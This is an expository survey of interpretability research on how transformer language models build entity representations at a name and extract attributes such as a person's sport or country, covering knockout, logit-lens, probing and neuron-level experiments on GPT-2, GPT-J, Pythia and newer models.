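# Shared entity representations and attribute extraction in language models

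## The claim and the tests it has to pass

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Doing this well requires many facts, which the model stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and not in a table that a person could read. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, have spent several years working out how a model retrieves a single fact. Much of their evidence fits a fairly simple account. When the model processes a name, its early layers build one internal vector that carries many facts about whoever has that name, and later components then extract the fact needed to continue the sentence.

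Any decent language model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "Michael Jordan is from the country of" and "Michael Jordan plays in a league called the" with basketball, the United States and the NBA. Each of these facts has a subject (the name "Michael Jordan"), a relation (such as "plays the sport of") and an attribute (such as "basketball"). The entity is the man himself, as opposed to his name.

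A network could answer questions about Jordan's sport, country and league with a separate rule for each, such as one that raises the score of "basketball" when "Jordan" and "sport" appear together. Or it could use the name alone to retrieve a single record of the person, then extract whichever fact the question asks for. Both arrangements hold the same three facts, so we can't tell which one a model uses just by asking it these questions. With a single record, the model's internal state would contain Jordan's country, sport and league as soon as it had read his name, whereas separate rules would retrieve each fact only when the text brought it up.

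### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (80 of them in Llama-70B, one of the larger models that appear below). Each token position has its own running vector, which specialists call the residual stream, and each layer only adds to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update at position *i* in layer *l* as two additions:

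$$x_i^{mid} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{mid} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{mid})$$

The sum in the first step runs over the attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position so far. It takes the dot product of the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted average of information from those positions to the current one. This is how information can travel from "Jordan" to the end of the sentence. The second step is the MLP layer (FFN, for feed-forward network, in the formula), which processes each position separately.

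Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give an idealised example of what an MLP layer can contribute. Its first matrix detects that "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" occur together, a threshold function drops weak signals, and its second matrix adds directions for "in San Francisco", "opened in 1937" and "designed by Joseph Strauss" to the running vector. A single detection therefore adds all three facts before any question has come up.

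After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier vector, such as the one at "Jordan" halfway through the layers, and lists the tokens that score highest. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's vectors to predict some property, such as whether the person is American. A linear probe computes *w·x + b* and uses the sign as its prediction. If the probe succeeds, the information is in the vector and easy to extract, but the model may not use it.

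To test whether a model uses the information in an internal vector, researchers can patch the vector from one run into another and see what changes. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-70B in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. One prompt had a list of things and a request for the fruit; another had a different list and a request for the vehicle. They saved the query vectors of 79 attention heads at the end of the fruit prompt and inserted them at the end of the vehicle prompt. In 86% of test cases, the model then ranked the fruit in the second list above the other items. Cutting those heads off from the list reduced the model's accuracy to 22.5%, while cutting off 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. A probe could have shown that the heads' vectors encoded "fruit", but not that this information steered the model's choice, as the swap did.

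### A name before its question

In these models, the vector at each position depends only on that token and the tokens before it. The three sentences about Jordan all begin with the same two words, so the vector at "Jordan" is identical in all three. This follows from the architecture and needs no experiment.

The vector at "Jordan" could hold little more than the name, which the model would copy to the end of the sentence and use to look up the attribute once the relation is available. However, lookup takes layers, and fewer remain after an attention head has copied the name. Training also favors computing attributes earlier, because gradients from an error at the end of the sentence flow back through the attention heads to the position of "Jordan" and reward storing useful information there in advance. Wu and colleagues (2024) call this pre-caching in *Do language models plan ahead for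 future tokens?* They contrast it with "breadcrumbs", where the model computes only what helps predict the next word, and this happens to be useful later as well. After "Michael Jordan" the next word may well be "scored", so information about basketball helps immediately, whereas information about his country mostly helps later. Wu and colleagues trained some models with the gradients between positions blocked, and found that models the size of GPT-2 did little pre-caching, while larger ones did more.

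Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe another way a full record can form at a name. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it helps in one place also appears in places where it is useless. If some texts mention the NBA straight after Jordan's name, the weights that learn to bring up the NBA there will also do so in texts about his childhood. A full record at the name therefore doesn't require anything like foresight. Pre-caching does seem to matter in the small models they trained on children's stories. Blocking it raised the prediction error from 2.53 to 3.29, though it barely affected the models' grasp of grammar.

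When the relation comes before the name, as in "The sport played by Michael Jordan is", the model could retrieve only basketball at "Jordan". The list experiments suggest that models do take such shortcuts. When Sharma and colleagues placed the request before the list, swapping the heads' query vectors had almost no effect. Llama-70B appeared to judge each item as it read it and mark the one that matched. To check this, they gave one item the vectors it had in a run where it was the right answer and removed the mark from the others. The model then picked that item, regardless of what either run had requested. The model still partly used the query-vector mechanism, since query vectors from request-first prompts had the expected effect in about 40% of cases when moved into request-last prompts.

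There is less evidence on order for stored facts. Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, split their prompts by whether the subject came first, and blocked attention from the last position to earlier ones a few layers at a time. Information from the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers either way. This mildly supports a single mechanism, but it concerns only timing. Either a full record of the subject or a single attribute, such as "basketball", could reach the last position in those layers.

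### Two senses of "world model", and a rival

If the record exists, some researchers would say that the model has a small piece of a world model, and others would find that absurd. Part of the disagreement comes from the term "world model", which *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out has no precise definition.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a deliberately undemanding definition. It splits the network's computation into two stages, *f₁* and then *f₂*, with an internal state in between. A world *w* gives rise to the input through some process of observation *α* (people watch basketball, write about it, and the text reaches the model). The internal state contains a world model if there is a simple function *g*, such as a linear map, for which *g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)*, where *φ* is a simple description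 of the world that a person could understand, such as the sport Jordan plays. Three further conditions keep the definition from being trivial. An equally simple function must not be able to get the same description directly from the input, nor from the output, and changing the description inside the network must change the output. The first condition is harder to meet than it seems. Statistics of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of geography, so finding countries in a model's vectors does not by itself show that the network computed anything about them.

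This definition doesn't involve simulation. Beckmann and Queloz's is similarly modest. For example, a model has what they call state-of-the-world understanding when it can state that Jordan is a basketball player because something inside it links him to the sport, not merely because the sentence is a likely string.

Other definitions of a world model are much stricter. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, reserves the term for compressed models that can be run forward, capture causes and yield predictions. Mitchell also describes a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that goes from a lookup table to a map, then to an orrery (a clockwork model of the planets), and finally to a simulator that can answer questions such as what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) counts an internal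 state as a world model when it represents the consequences of acting on the world, not when it only stores context.

The requirements for a world model need some adapting for entities, since nobody acts on Michael Jordan's birthplace. The requirement that the parts of the state be consistent with one another still applies. For example, a person who plays in the NBA plays basketball, and a person born in Lyon was born in France. An entity's state resembles a world model in the weak sense if it represents a thing in the world and is useful for many tasks. In the strong sense, its parts must also constrain one another.

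Under the rival account, there may be no such state, only a "bag of heuristics", a phrase Nikankin and colleagues used in their work on arithmetic. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that predicts the model's answer without carrying out the whole correct rule. A weighted sum of enough cues gives mostly correct answers. The paper calls this a simplified description of the model, which other mechanisms might also fit.

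The best-known dispute between the two accounts concerns the board game Othello. Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer only on sequences of legal moves, found the state of the board in its internal vectors, and changed its next move by editing that state. As Mitchell (2025) recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, linear probes failed at first, and the more powerful probes that succeeded might have worked out the board themselves. Then Neel Nanda and collaborators relabelled the squares from black and white to "mine" and "yours", and linear probes reached 99.5% accuracy, which showed that the vectors did encode the board. But in 2024 a group of students looked at how the network computed the board and found many local rules. One neuron, for example, updates three particular squares if A4 has just been played and B4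 and C4 are occupied. Such rules are sometimes wrong and sometimes contradict each other, but their sum usually comes out right.

Othello also shows how training can make a state uneven. Rofin and colleagues found that probes were less accurate on squares that don't affect which moves are legal next than on squares that do. The network had learned the squares that don't only through the indirect routes, pre-caching and shared weights. A record of Jordan could be uneven in the same way, representing his sport more accurately than his secondary school. Failures on unusual cases also suggest unevenness. In 2025, Quanta Magazine described a model that gave good directions through Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets.

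Facts about people differ from Othello and arithmetic because no correct algorithm computes "basketball" from "Michael Jordan", so the network has to have stored the fact. The heuristic alternative is therefore a collection of narrow associations, each tied to a phrasing or a guess, such as assuming that someone with an American-sounding name is American. Li and colleagues think that many networks combine a model of the world with heuristics of this sort.

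### Six tests

The dispute becomes tractable once it turns into things that an experimenter can check.

1. The state is built from the name, whatever the question. Jordan's country should be in the vector at "Jordan" even in a sentence about sport. When the name comes first its vector is bound to be the same, so the revealing prompts are the ones that put the relation first.
2. It holds several attributes at once. Probes or the logit lens should find sport, country and league in one vector.
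3. Different components take different attributes from it. These need not wait for their question: Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found attention heads that still extract "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
4. Swapping the state changes every answer, as if the sentence had named someone else. With the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's vector in place of Jordan's, the model should give ice hockey, Canada and the NHL.
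5. The same record serves every way of asking, including a direct question, a multiple-choice list and a sentence to complete.
6. Changing one attribute changes those that depend on it. If an edit makes Jordan a hockey player, his league should change and his height should not.

A plain database row would pass the first five tests. The row for Jordan exists before anyone queries it, has a column for each attribute, returns different columns for different queries, gives Gretzky's answers if someone swaps the rows, and works for any form of question that reaches it. It fails the sixth test, because overwriting "basketball" with "ice hockey" leaves "NBA" in the next column unless a programmer has added a rule linking the two. So passing tests 1 to 5 is evidence for the weak sense only.

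A set of separate rules should fail the second test, and usually the first and fifth, but it could well pass the fourth. If the vector at "Jordan" holds only the person's identity, and rules in later layers store every fact, replacing that identity with Gretzky's still changes all the answers. A swap is stronger evidence for a record when other evidence has already shown that the vector contains attributes.

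Failed edits also need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues note that many layers read from and write to the same running vector, so an effective edit may have to change several layers at once. If swapping in Gretzky's vector changes the sport but leaves the country American, the model may store countries elsewhere, or a head may have copied Jordan's country two layers before the swap.

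## How GPT-2 and GPT-J build a subject's representation and query it

The first three tests examine what information the vector at a name contains and how the model extracts it. The usual answer comes from one set of experiments in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023), which used GPT-2 (2019, the version with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (2021, 28 layers, 6 billion parameters). Other researchers have since run similar tests on newer models, and Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, call the resulting account the "canonical picture".

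Both models complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", and on this account they do so in three steps. First, in a step called enrichment, early MLP layers add facts about Beats Music to the vector at "Music", the last token of the name. Then information about the relation moves from "owned" to the final token, "by". Finally, attention heads at "by" use that information to extract "Apple" from the vector at "Music".

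The queries came from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual prompts. Geva and colleagues kept only the queries that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J, so their account covers only successful recall. It also covers only the first token of each answer, which may be a fragment such as "Wash" for Washington.

### Blocking the route to the final token

To find out when the final token receives what it needs, Geva and colleagues cut particular attention connections and measured the damage, a method they call attention knockout. Setting a head's score between position *r* and an earlier position *c* to minus infinity makes the attention weight *A* exactly zero, and the other positions share out what *c* would have received:

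$$\mathrm{score}_{rc} = -\infty \;\Rightarrow\; A_{rc} = 0$$

They did this for every head in a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), centring the window on each layer in turn. When the final token, "by", could not attend to the subject's tokens, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. So information about the relation seems to reach the final token before information about the subject does. Blocking the relation tokens in a single layer of GPT-2 made no visible difference, which suggests that the relation information arrives over several layers.

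In another experiment, the prompt's final token could see only one token of the subject's name. When that was the name's last token, the model usually kept its prediction. When it was the first or next-to-last token, the prediction's probability dropped by 50% to 100%. This makes sense because only the last token's vector can depend on the whole name.

The 60% figure is probably too high. Blocking the first token of a prompt does a lot of harm in these models whatever the token is, and in "Beats Music is owned by" the first token belongs to the subject. The harm is likely because transformers tend to put spare attention on the first position, and a knockout moves that attention somewhere unusual. With the first position left open, blocking the subject caused a drop of at most 40%. In GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation tokens in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to under 5%. The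 two peaks remained, in the same order. The ablation in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) always leaves the first token visible, to remove information while keeping the model working fairly normally.

Multiplying each vector by the gradient of the answer's score estimates how much that vector contributes to the score, and it gives similar results without blocking anything. For "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "owned" matters only in the first few layers. On average over all queries, the subject's vectors stay relevant for about two thirds of the model's depth, after which the final token's vector matters most.

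### Reading the vector at the name

The knockout shows that important information leaves "Music" in the middle and upper layers, but not what that information is. To find out, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector at the end of each name and kept the 50 top-scoring words. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the words for "Iron Man" included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. For the hockey player Mark Messier, layer 25 gave mostly words that often follow names, such as "Jr", "Sr" and "era". By layer 35, the list included NHL, Rangers, Canucks and Oilers.

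To score such lists automatically, they defined the attributes rate. For each subject *s* they retrieved 100 paragraphs from English Wikipedia with a keyword search, and kept only those that contained the exact name. They then split the text into tokens and dropped common words and fragments shorter than three characters. This left a set *A_s* of about 1,150 words per subject for GPT-2 and about 1,070 for GPT-J. If *T* is the set of 50 top-scoring words, then

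$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

At the last token of the name, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 2% for fifty tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. The rate was much lower at the first token of the name, the token just after the name and the end of the prompt.

Some attributes are already in the subject's name, as "Music" is in "Beats Music". The token embeddings, the vectors the model starts with, had an attributes rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J when using the best token of each name. Averaging a name's embeddings gave only 4.1% and 11.5%. The layers must therefore add most of the attributes that the logit lens later finds.

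To see which layers enrich the subject's representation, Geva and colleagues set the MLP or attention updates at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive layers, then measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Cancelling the early MLP updates lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while cancelling attention updates lowered it by less than 30%. This is the main evidence that MLP layers enrich the representation.

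An MLP layer's update is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, and the logit lens can map each vector to tokens separately. For Beats Music, one vector with a large weight in layer 20 gives Technologies, Apple, iPod, iOS and cloud. For Leonard Bernstein, one in layer 4 gives violin, opera, composer and Orchestra. These tokens look like facts about the subject, but those in other examples look more like a category. For the English footballer Mark Walters, a vector in layer 10 gives midfielder and striker, but also rebounds and touchdowns, and for a compact car, one in layer 19 gives bike, truck and streetcar. Geva and colleagues picked these examples by hand and did not count how often such updates occur.

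The attributes rate doesn't distinguish between recalling a particular player and only placing the name among sportsmen, since "midfielder" counts as a hit in both cases. At layer 40, the top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Thailand and Bangkok, which suggests that part of the vector may represent the region. A rate near 50% therefore means that many of the top words are relevant, but not that the model has recalled 25 separate facts about the entity.

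### Taking out "Apple"

If heads at "by" extract the attribute, their contribution should look like "Apple". Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the update that each attention layer adds at the final token, leaving out everything already in the running vector. They counted an extraction event in layer *ℓ* when the top word of the update was the model's eventual answer:

$$\arg\max\,(E\,a_N^{\ell}) = \arg\max\,(p_N^{L})$$

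Here *a* is the attention update at the final position *N*, *E* is the embedding matrix, which also converts vectors into word scores, and *p* is the model's final distribution over words. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer had an extraction event in 68.2% of queries, and on average about two layers did. At least one MLP layer had an extraction event at the final token in 31.3% of queries. In 17.4% of cases, the MLP extraction repeated an earlier one by attention, while in another 10.2% attention never extracted the answer. GPT-J's rates were higher, at 76.7% for attention and 41% for MLP layers.

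They then repeated the count with parts of the prompt hidden from the final token.

| What the final token could attend to | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| The whole subject and itself | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| The last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Only the first token of the prompt | 0% | 0% |

In GPT-2, the last token of the name and the final token of the prompt together account for about two thirds of the normal extraction rate, and the other name tokens add nothing. GPT-J does noticeably better when the whole name is available. Its earlier name tokens may hold useful information, or the first-position effect may again explain the difference, since the name often begins the prompt.

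Extraction still occurs in about 30% of GPT-2's queries when the subject is hidden. Some answers are probably guessable from the relation alone. In other cases, information about the subject may have reached the final token by another route.

### How much of the fact the heads supply

Two further results make it hard to treat the extraction step as simple copying.

Whenever an attention layer extracted the answer, Geva and colleagues checked where the same word ranked in the logit lens reading of the subject representation that the layer was attending to. Its average rank was 999.5, so the heads moved the word up about a thousand places, to the top of their own update. A few very bad cases can easily inflate an average rank, so the answer may rank higher for a typical query. But the result fits the examples above, where the top 50 words are mostly associations with the subject and the requested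 attribute may be much lower on the list.

The other result comes from the heads' weights. Whatever a head reads, it multiplies by a fixed matrix, *W_VO*. Placing that matrix between two copies of the embedding matrix gives a table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary:

$$G = E^{T}\, W_{VO}\, E$$

The entry in row "iPod" and column "Apple" estimates how strongly the head promotes "Apple" when it reads the embedding of "iPod" before any layer has added to it. Geva and colleagues checked whether the answer was among the ten largest entries in the row of any token in the subject's name. A head had such an entry for 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 these pairs were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10% of queries, and their strongest entries cover hundreds of pairs, such as Helsinki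 with Finnish, Korean with Seoul and Sven with Swedish.

Some of these pairs are facts, and others are good guesses based on the form of a name. For Philippus van Limborch, a Dutch theologian, one head links the token "van" to Dutch, Netherlands and Amsterdam. This gives the right city without using any facts about him, and it is the kind of narrow rule the heuristic account predicts. This rule can also work on a fully enriched vector, because layers only add to the running vector and the embedding of "van" is still part of the sum.

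So in a sizeable minority of cases the extractor could supply the fact, and the subject representation would only need to identify the subject. However, Geva and colleagues showed that attention heads extract attributes less often when the subject's representation is unfinished. They took the subject's vectors from an early layer (0, 1, 5, 10 or 20) and fed them to the attention heads in all later layers, as if enrichment had stopped there. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same to the relation's tokens mattered less, and almost all of their preparation happens in the first layer. The extraction rate fell to 0.05 with raw embeddings at the non-subject positions, but was 0.59 with vectors from after layer 1.

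The drop shows that the heads need something the MLP layers add to the name. This could be the attributes themselves, or only a clear identification of the subject, which the heads would use to look the fact up in their own weights. The drop doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because stopping enrichment early would make extraction fail in either case.

A newer experiment has the same ambiguity. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the vector at the subject from a given layer upwards and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. That layer was on average about 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. They take this as the point where the attribute is available. The test shows that the subject's position needs no further processing after that layer, but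 components at other positions could still add the fact.

### What the measurements can miss

Much of this evidence depends on reading vectors as words, and Geva and colleagues say that such readings are only approximate, especially in early layers. Because the logit lens works better near the output, errors in the readings could explain why the attributes rate rises with depth. They reply that the rate is low at the embeddings and keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is best, so the whole trend is unlikely to be an artefact. This doesn't help much with interpreting the thousandth-place rank, because a vector can contain a fact in a form that the unembedding matrix does not pick out. *PatchLens* (2026) warns more generally that information a model relies on "may not appear as a top-ranked token at all". A head's matrix could turn a direction that means "owned by Apple"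 into one that raises the word "Apple". In that case the heads would only change the format of a fact already in the vector.

Knockouts are weak in a different way, because information can get around the blocked connection. Even if the heads at "by" cannot attend to "Music" in layers 20 to 28, information from "Music" may already have reached "by" in layer 15, or may reach it through "owned". Blocking several layers at once reduces this leakage but doesn't rule it out. The method therefore tends to understate how much a position matters, although the first-position effect pushes the estimate the other way. Geva and colleagues argue that a connection is important if blocking it damages the answer, even when some information leaks around it, which seems right.

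A more important limitation here is that each query asks for only one attribute. The experiments show that the vector at the end of a name carries many words associated with the subject, and that attention heads need this vector to answer one question. They don't show that a single vector for Beats Music supplies both its owner and its country. The third and fourth tests require several questions about the same subject.

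### The same tests on newer models

Later work repeats parts of these experiments on newer models, and the finding that MLP layers enrich the subject's representation has replicated best. The most careful check is *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which tests Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and the same GPT-2 model. The attributes rate lacks a comparison between subjects, so the paper adds one. For each MLP update at the end of a name, it measures how much the update raises the scores of words associated with that subject, then subtracts how much it raises the scores of words associated with a different subject. In every model, the updates raised the subject's own words more. The difference peaked at between 0.04 and 0.40 on the scale the model uses to score words, and it was smallest in GPT-2, the model on which the account was built.

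The word lists left out the answer and other valid answers to the question. In prompts such as "The capital of Germany is", where the relation comes first and the model could have fetched only the capital, the updates at the name still favoured Germany's other associations. This is some of the better evidence for the first test, that the record doesn't depend on the question, though the effect is small. When a prompt opened with an irrelevant sentence about computers, MLP layers added associated words there too. The same method found no comparable enrichment at the names in sentences about people called only Mary and John, as expected if those names don't identify particular people.

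Kukreja and colleagues also measured how the early MLP updates affect the final answer, whereas Geva and colleagues had measured only their effect on the attributes rate. Cancelling the updates at the subject lowered the right answer's score by 3.10 to 5.46, depending on the model. A fall of 3.1 cuts the answer's odds by a factor of about 22 against a word whose score has not changed. The drop persisted when they replaced the updates with ones from another run, so it doesn't come only from later layers receiving an incomplete input. However, cancelling an update removes everything in it, not only the attributes.

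The roles of early MLP and attention sublayers vary across models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the sublayer test on 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, with 100 facts each. They also relaxed the attributes rate to count words close in meaning to those on the Wikipedia list. In most GPT models and in Llama-3.1-8B, cancelling early MLP updates lowered the rate most, as in 2023. In most Qwen models and in Llama-3.2-3B, cancelling early attention updates also lowered it a great deal. They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

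That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The last token of a name gets information about the earlier tokens through attention. If information about "Michael" never reaches "Jordan", the attributes will be wrong even if MLP layers store all of them. Another test in the same paper also points to the MLP layers. It uses a version of causal tracing, which measures how far restoring one internal vector repairs a damaged run. Cutting the most influential MLP layers in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters removed 84% of the repair, while cutting the most influential attention layers removed 8%. Choe and colleagues think this test underestimates attention's role, because information can go around a blocked attention layer. They do not know why the model families differ.

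The order in which subject and relation information reach the final token has held up less well. Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, ran the knockout on Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, and found that subject and relation both matter in layers 10 to 20, without the clear separation seen in GPT-2. For the prompt "The official religion in Thailand is", the top word at the final token can be "religion" about halfway through the layers, before "Buddhism" replaces it. The relation word ranked first at layer 16 in 43.3% of English prompts. Extraction of the answer began around layer 15 and peaked at layer 21, so the second and third steps overlap.

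Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested three multilingual models in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* and found that subject information reached the final token late, as in GPT-2. But information from the other tokens did not always come first. In EuroLLM, which has 9 billion parameters, those tokens mattered early and again in the later layers. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLP layers at the final token extracted the answer in most languages, often without attention extracting it earlier, while attention still dominated in English. Since GPT-2 and GPT-J learned mostly from English text, the prominent role of attention heads in the 2023 account may partly reflect the language of the prompts.

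Models other than transformers also depend on the subject. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), the same kind of blocking lowers the probability of the right answer in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which carry a running state from token to token. The dependence also appears in some wrong answers. In Llama-3-8B, according to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), the flow from the subject to the final token in the middle layers is strong both for correct answers and for false ones that draw on something the model associates with the subject. It is weaker for false answers with no such basis. A strong flow is therefore a sign that the model is using what it has stored about the subject, but it is little evidence of whether the answer is true.

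## How a name is turned into an entity

The enrichment measurements show that early MLP layers add words associated with a person to the vector at the end of the person's name. They don't show how those layers identify the right person when many people share the same first or last name. If a network only added up its associations for each token, any sum that gave basketball for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also give it for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, even if neither played basketball. Some part of the network therefore has to respond to the combination of tokens.

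In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to trace this step to individual neurons. They clearly identified which layers do what, but their account of how the layers do it is much less clear.

### From two tokens to a sport

The team studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the single task of identifying whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt opened with the example "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", so that the model would answer with a sport without favouring any of the three. The team kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model put more than 50% probability on the right answer. They acknowledge that some of those answers may be lucky guesses, though the threshold should exclude most of them.

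Google DeepMind researchers disabled one part of the network after another and checked how often the rest still picked the right sport. Their simplified circuit has three stages.

Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 bring a name together by copying its earlier tokens to the position of the last one. Disabling attention in either layer severely reduced accuracy, while disabling it from layer 2 upwards reduced it only slightly. For athletes with two-token names, the result is close to the sum of two vectors, one looked up for the first name and one for the surname. The two lookup tables are different, so "Duncan" as a first name doesn't get mixed up with "Duncan" as a surname.

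MLP layers 2 to 6 turn that sum into something that contains the sport. Later MLP layers seem mostly to amplify it.

The last stage is a linear readout. One attention head in layer 16 attends from the end of the prompt to the name. Multiplying this head's weights by the unembedding vectors for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" gives a three-way linear classifier without any training. When this classifier replaced everything from layer 16 upwards, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. On vectors from earlier layers, the classifier was about 90% accurate by layer 6 and levelled off around layer 8. With attention disabled from layer 2 and all the text before the name removed, the circuit still reached 94% accuracy with enough MLP layers, and 85% if it stopped at layer 6.

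The GPT-2 experiments left open whether the vector at a name contains attributes or only identifies the subject, leaving later heads to supply the fact. A separate test by Google DeepMind's researchers helps answer this. They trained a classifier to predict an athlete's sport, using 80% of the two-token athletes, and tested it on the other 20%. On the summed name tokens it was right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Accuracy then rose through the MLP layers, jumping noticeably between layers 4 and 5. A vector that only identified each athlete would give the classifier little basis for predicting the sport of athletes it hadn't seen, so the MLP layers must be adding something that players of the same sport have in common. But the test covered only one attribute with three possible values, and doesn't show whether the same vector also holds the athlete's country or league.

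### How much the earlier text matters

The Tiger Woods example could have prompted the model to look up sports. To check, the team gave Pythia only a start-of-text marker and a name, such as "George Brett", and applied the classifier to the vector at the end of the name. Accuracy dropped only a little. This is direct evidence for the first of the six tests, since the sport can be read from the vector even when the text hasn't mentioned sport.

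Google DeepMind's team tested whether early layers ignore distant text in general. They cut arbitrary passages down to the last few tokens and compared the vectors at the final token before and after the cut, using cosine similarity (1 means that two vectors point the same way) after subtracting the average vector. With five tokens left, the vectors were much more similar in the early layers than in the later ones. The similarity was still below 1, and usually was even with ten tokens left, so the team calls this a soft specialisation. The result also depended heavily on the kind of token. Vectors at full stops, commas and words like "the" took in more of the distant text, while those at ordinary words and word fragments, which make up names, hardly changed in layer 0.

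For some names, though, the earlier text is essential. "Georgia", for example, is both a country and an American state. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, used sentences with labelled entities to measure how well the vectors at mentions of the same entity cluster together, apart from those of other entities. A perfect score is 1. For ambiguous names, Llama-2 7B scored 0.38 at layer 0 and 0.87 at layer 8 of 32, by which point the vectors for the two Georgias had separated. For entities that go by several names, the score rose from 0.3 to 0.81. It was only 0.5 when the names had little spelling in common, as with the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also called Taugrés.

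Sakata and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice and used the vector at the second mention of the name. By then the model had already processed the words that follow the name, which it could not have done on a first reading. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use context to represent a specific entity in the vector at a name, but it probably overstates how well the model does so when it reads a sentence once.

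None of this conflicts with the athlete result. The athletes were people whom the model could identify by name, so the context had little left to do. The first test is about whether the question changes the record, and context can help to choose between two Georgias without affecting which facts about the chosen one go into the vector. (Michael Jordan is not a perfectly clean example either, since a well-known machine learning researcher has the same name.)

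### What the neurons do

A neuron in an MLP layer has an input vector, which it compares with the running vector, and an output vector, which it adds to the running vector in proportion to the match. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to explain the lookup in layers 2 to 6 at the level of individual neurons, but say they mostly failed.

The initial hypothesis was the simplest one that seemed efficient. Each neuron would fire for several athletes, for instance whenever "Michael" or "Tim" comes before "Jordan" or "Duncan", and add every fact about all of them. This neuron would also fire for "Tim Jordan". But each athlete would activate a different group of neurons, so the correct facts would add up and the wrong ones would roughly cancel.

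If this were so, the same neurons should matter for everything the model can recall about one person. The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia recalls correctly. They replaced the activation of one neuron at a time in layers 2 to 6 with its average and measured how much this impaired recall of each fact. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. Only the year of his NBA draft (1984) and a year he played in the Olympics (1992) showed a moderate correlation, perhaps because both are years. The researchers note that other neurons might compensate for the one replaced, which would make the measurement less accurate.

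The scheme also requires each neuron to detect the combination of names by itself. To measure this, let *A* stand for "the first name is Michael", *B* for "the surname is Jordan", and *E* for the average activation over names of each kind:

$$E(A \wedge B) - E(\neg A \wedge B) - E(A \wedge \neg B) + E(\neg A \wedge \neg B)$$

The result, or excess, is zero for a neuron that only adds up separate contributions from the two names, and positive for one that responds to the pair. Each neuron applies a threshold-like function to its input, and the median share of the total excess reaching the sport readout that arose in this step was about 23%. Most of the combining of the names had therefore happened in earlier neurons. Consistent with this, cutting the connections between the MLP layers damaged the answers.

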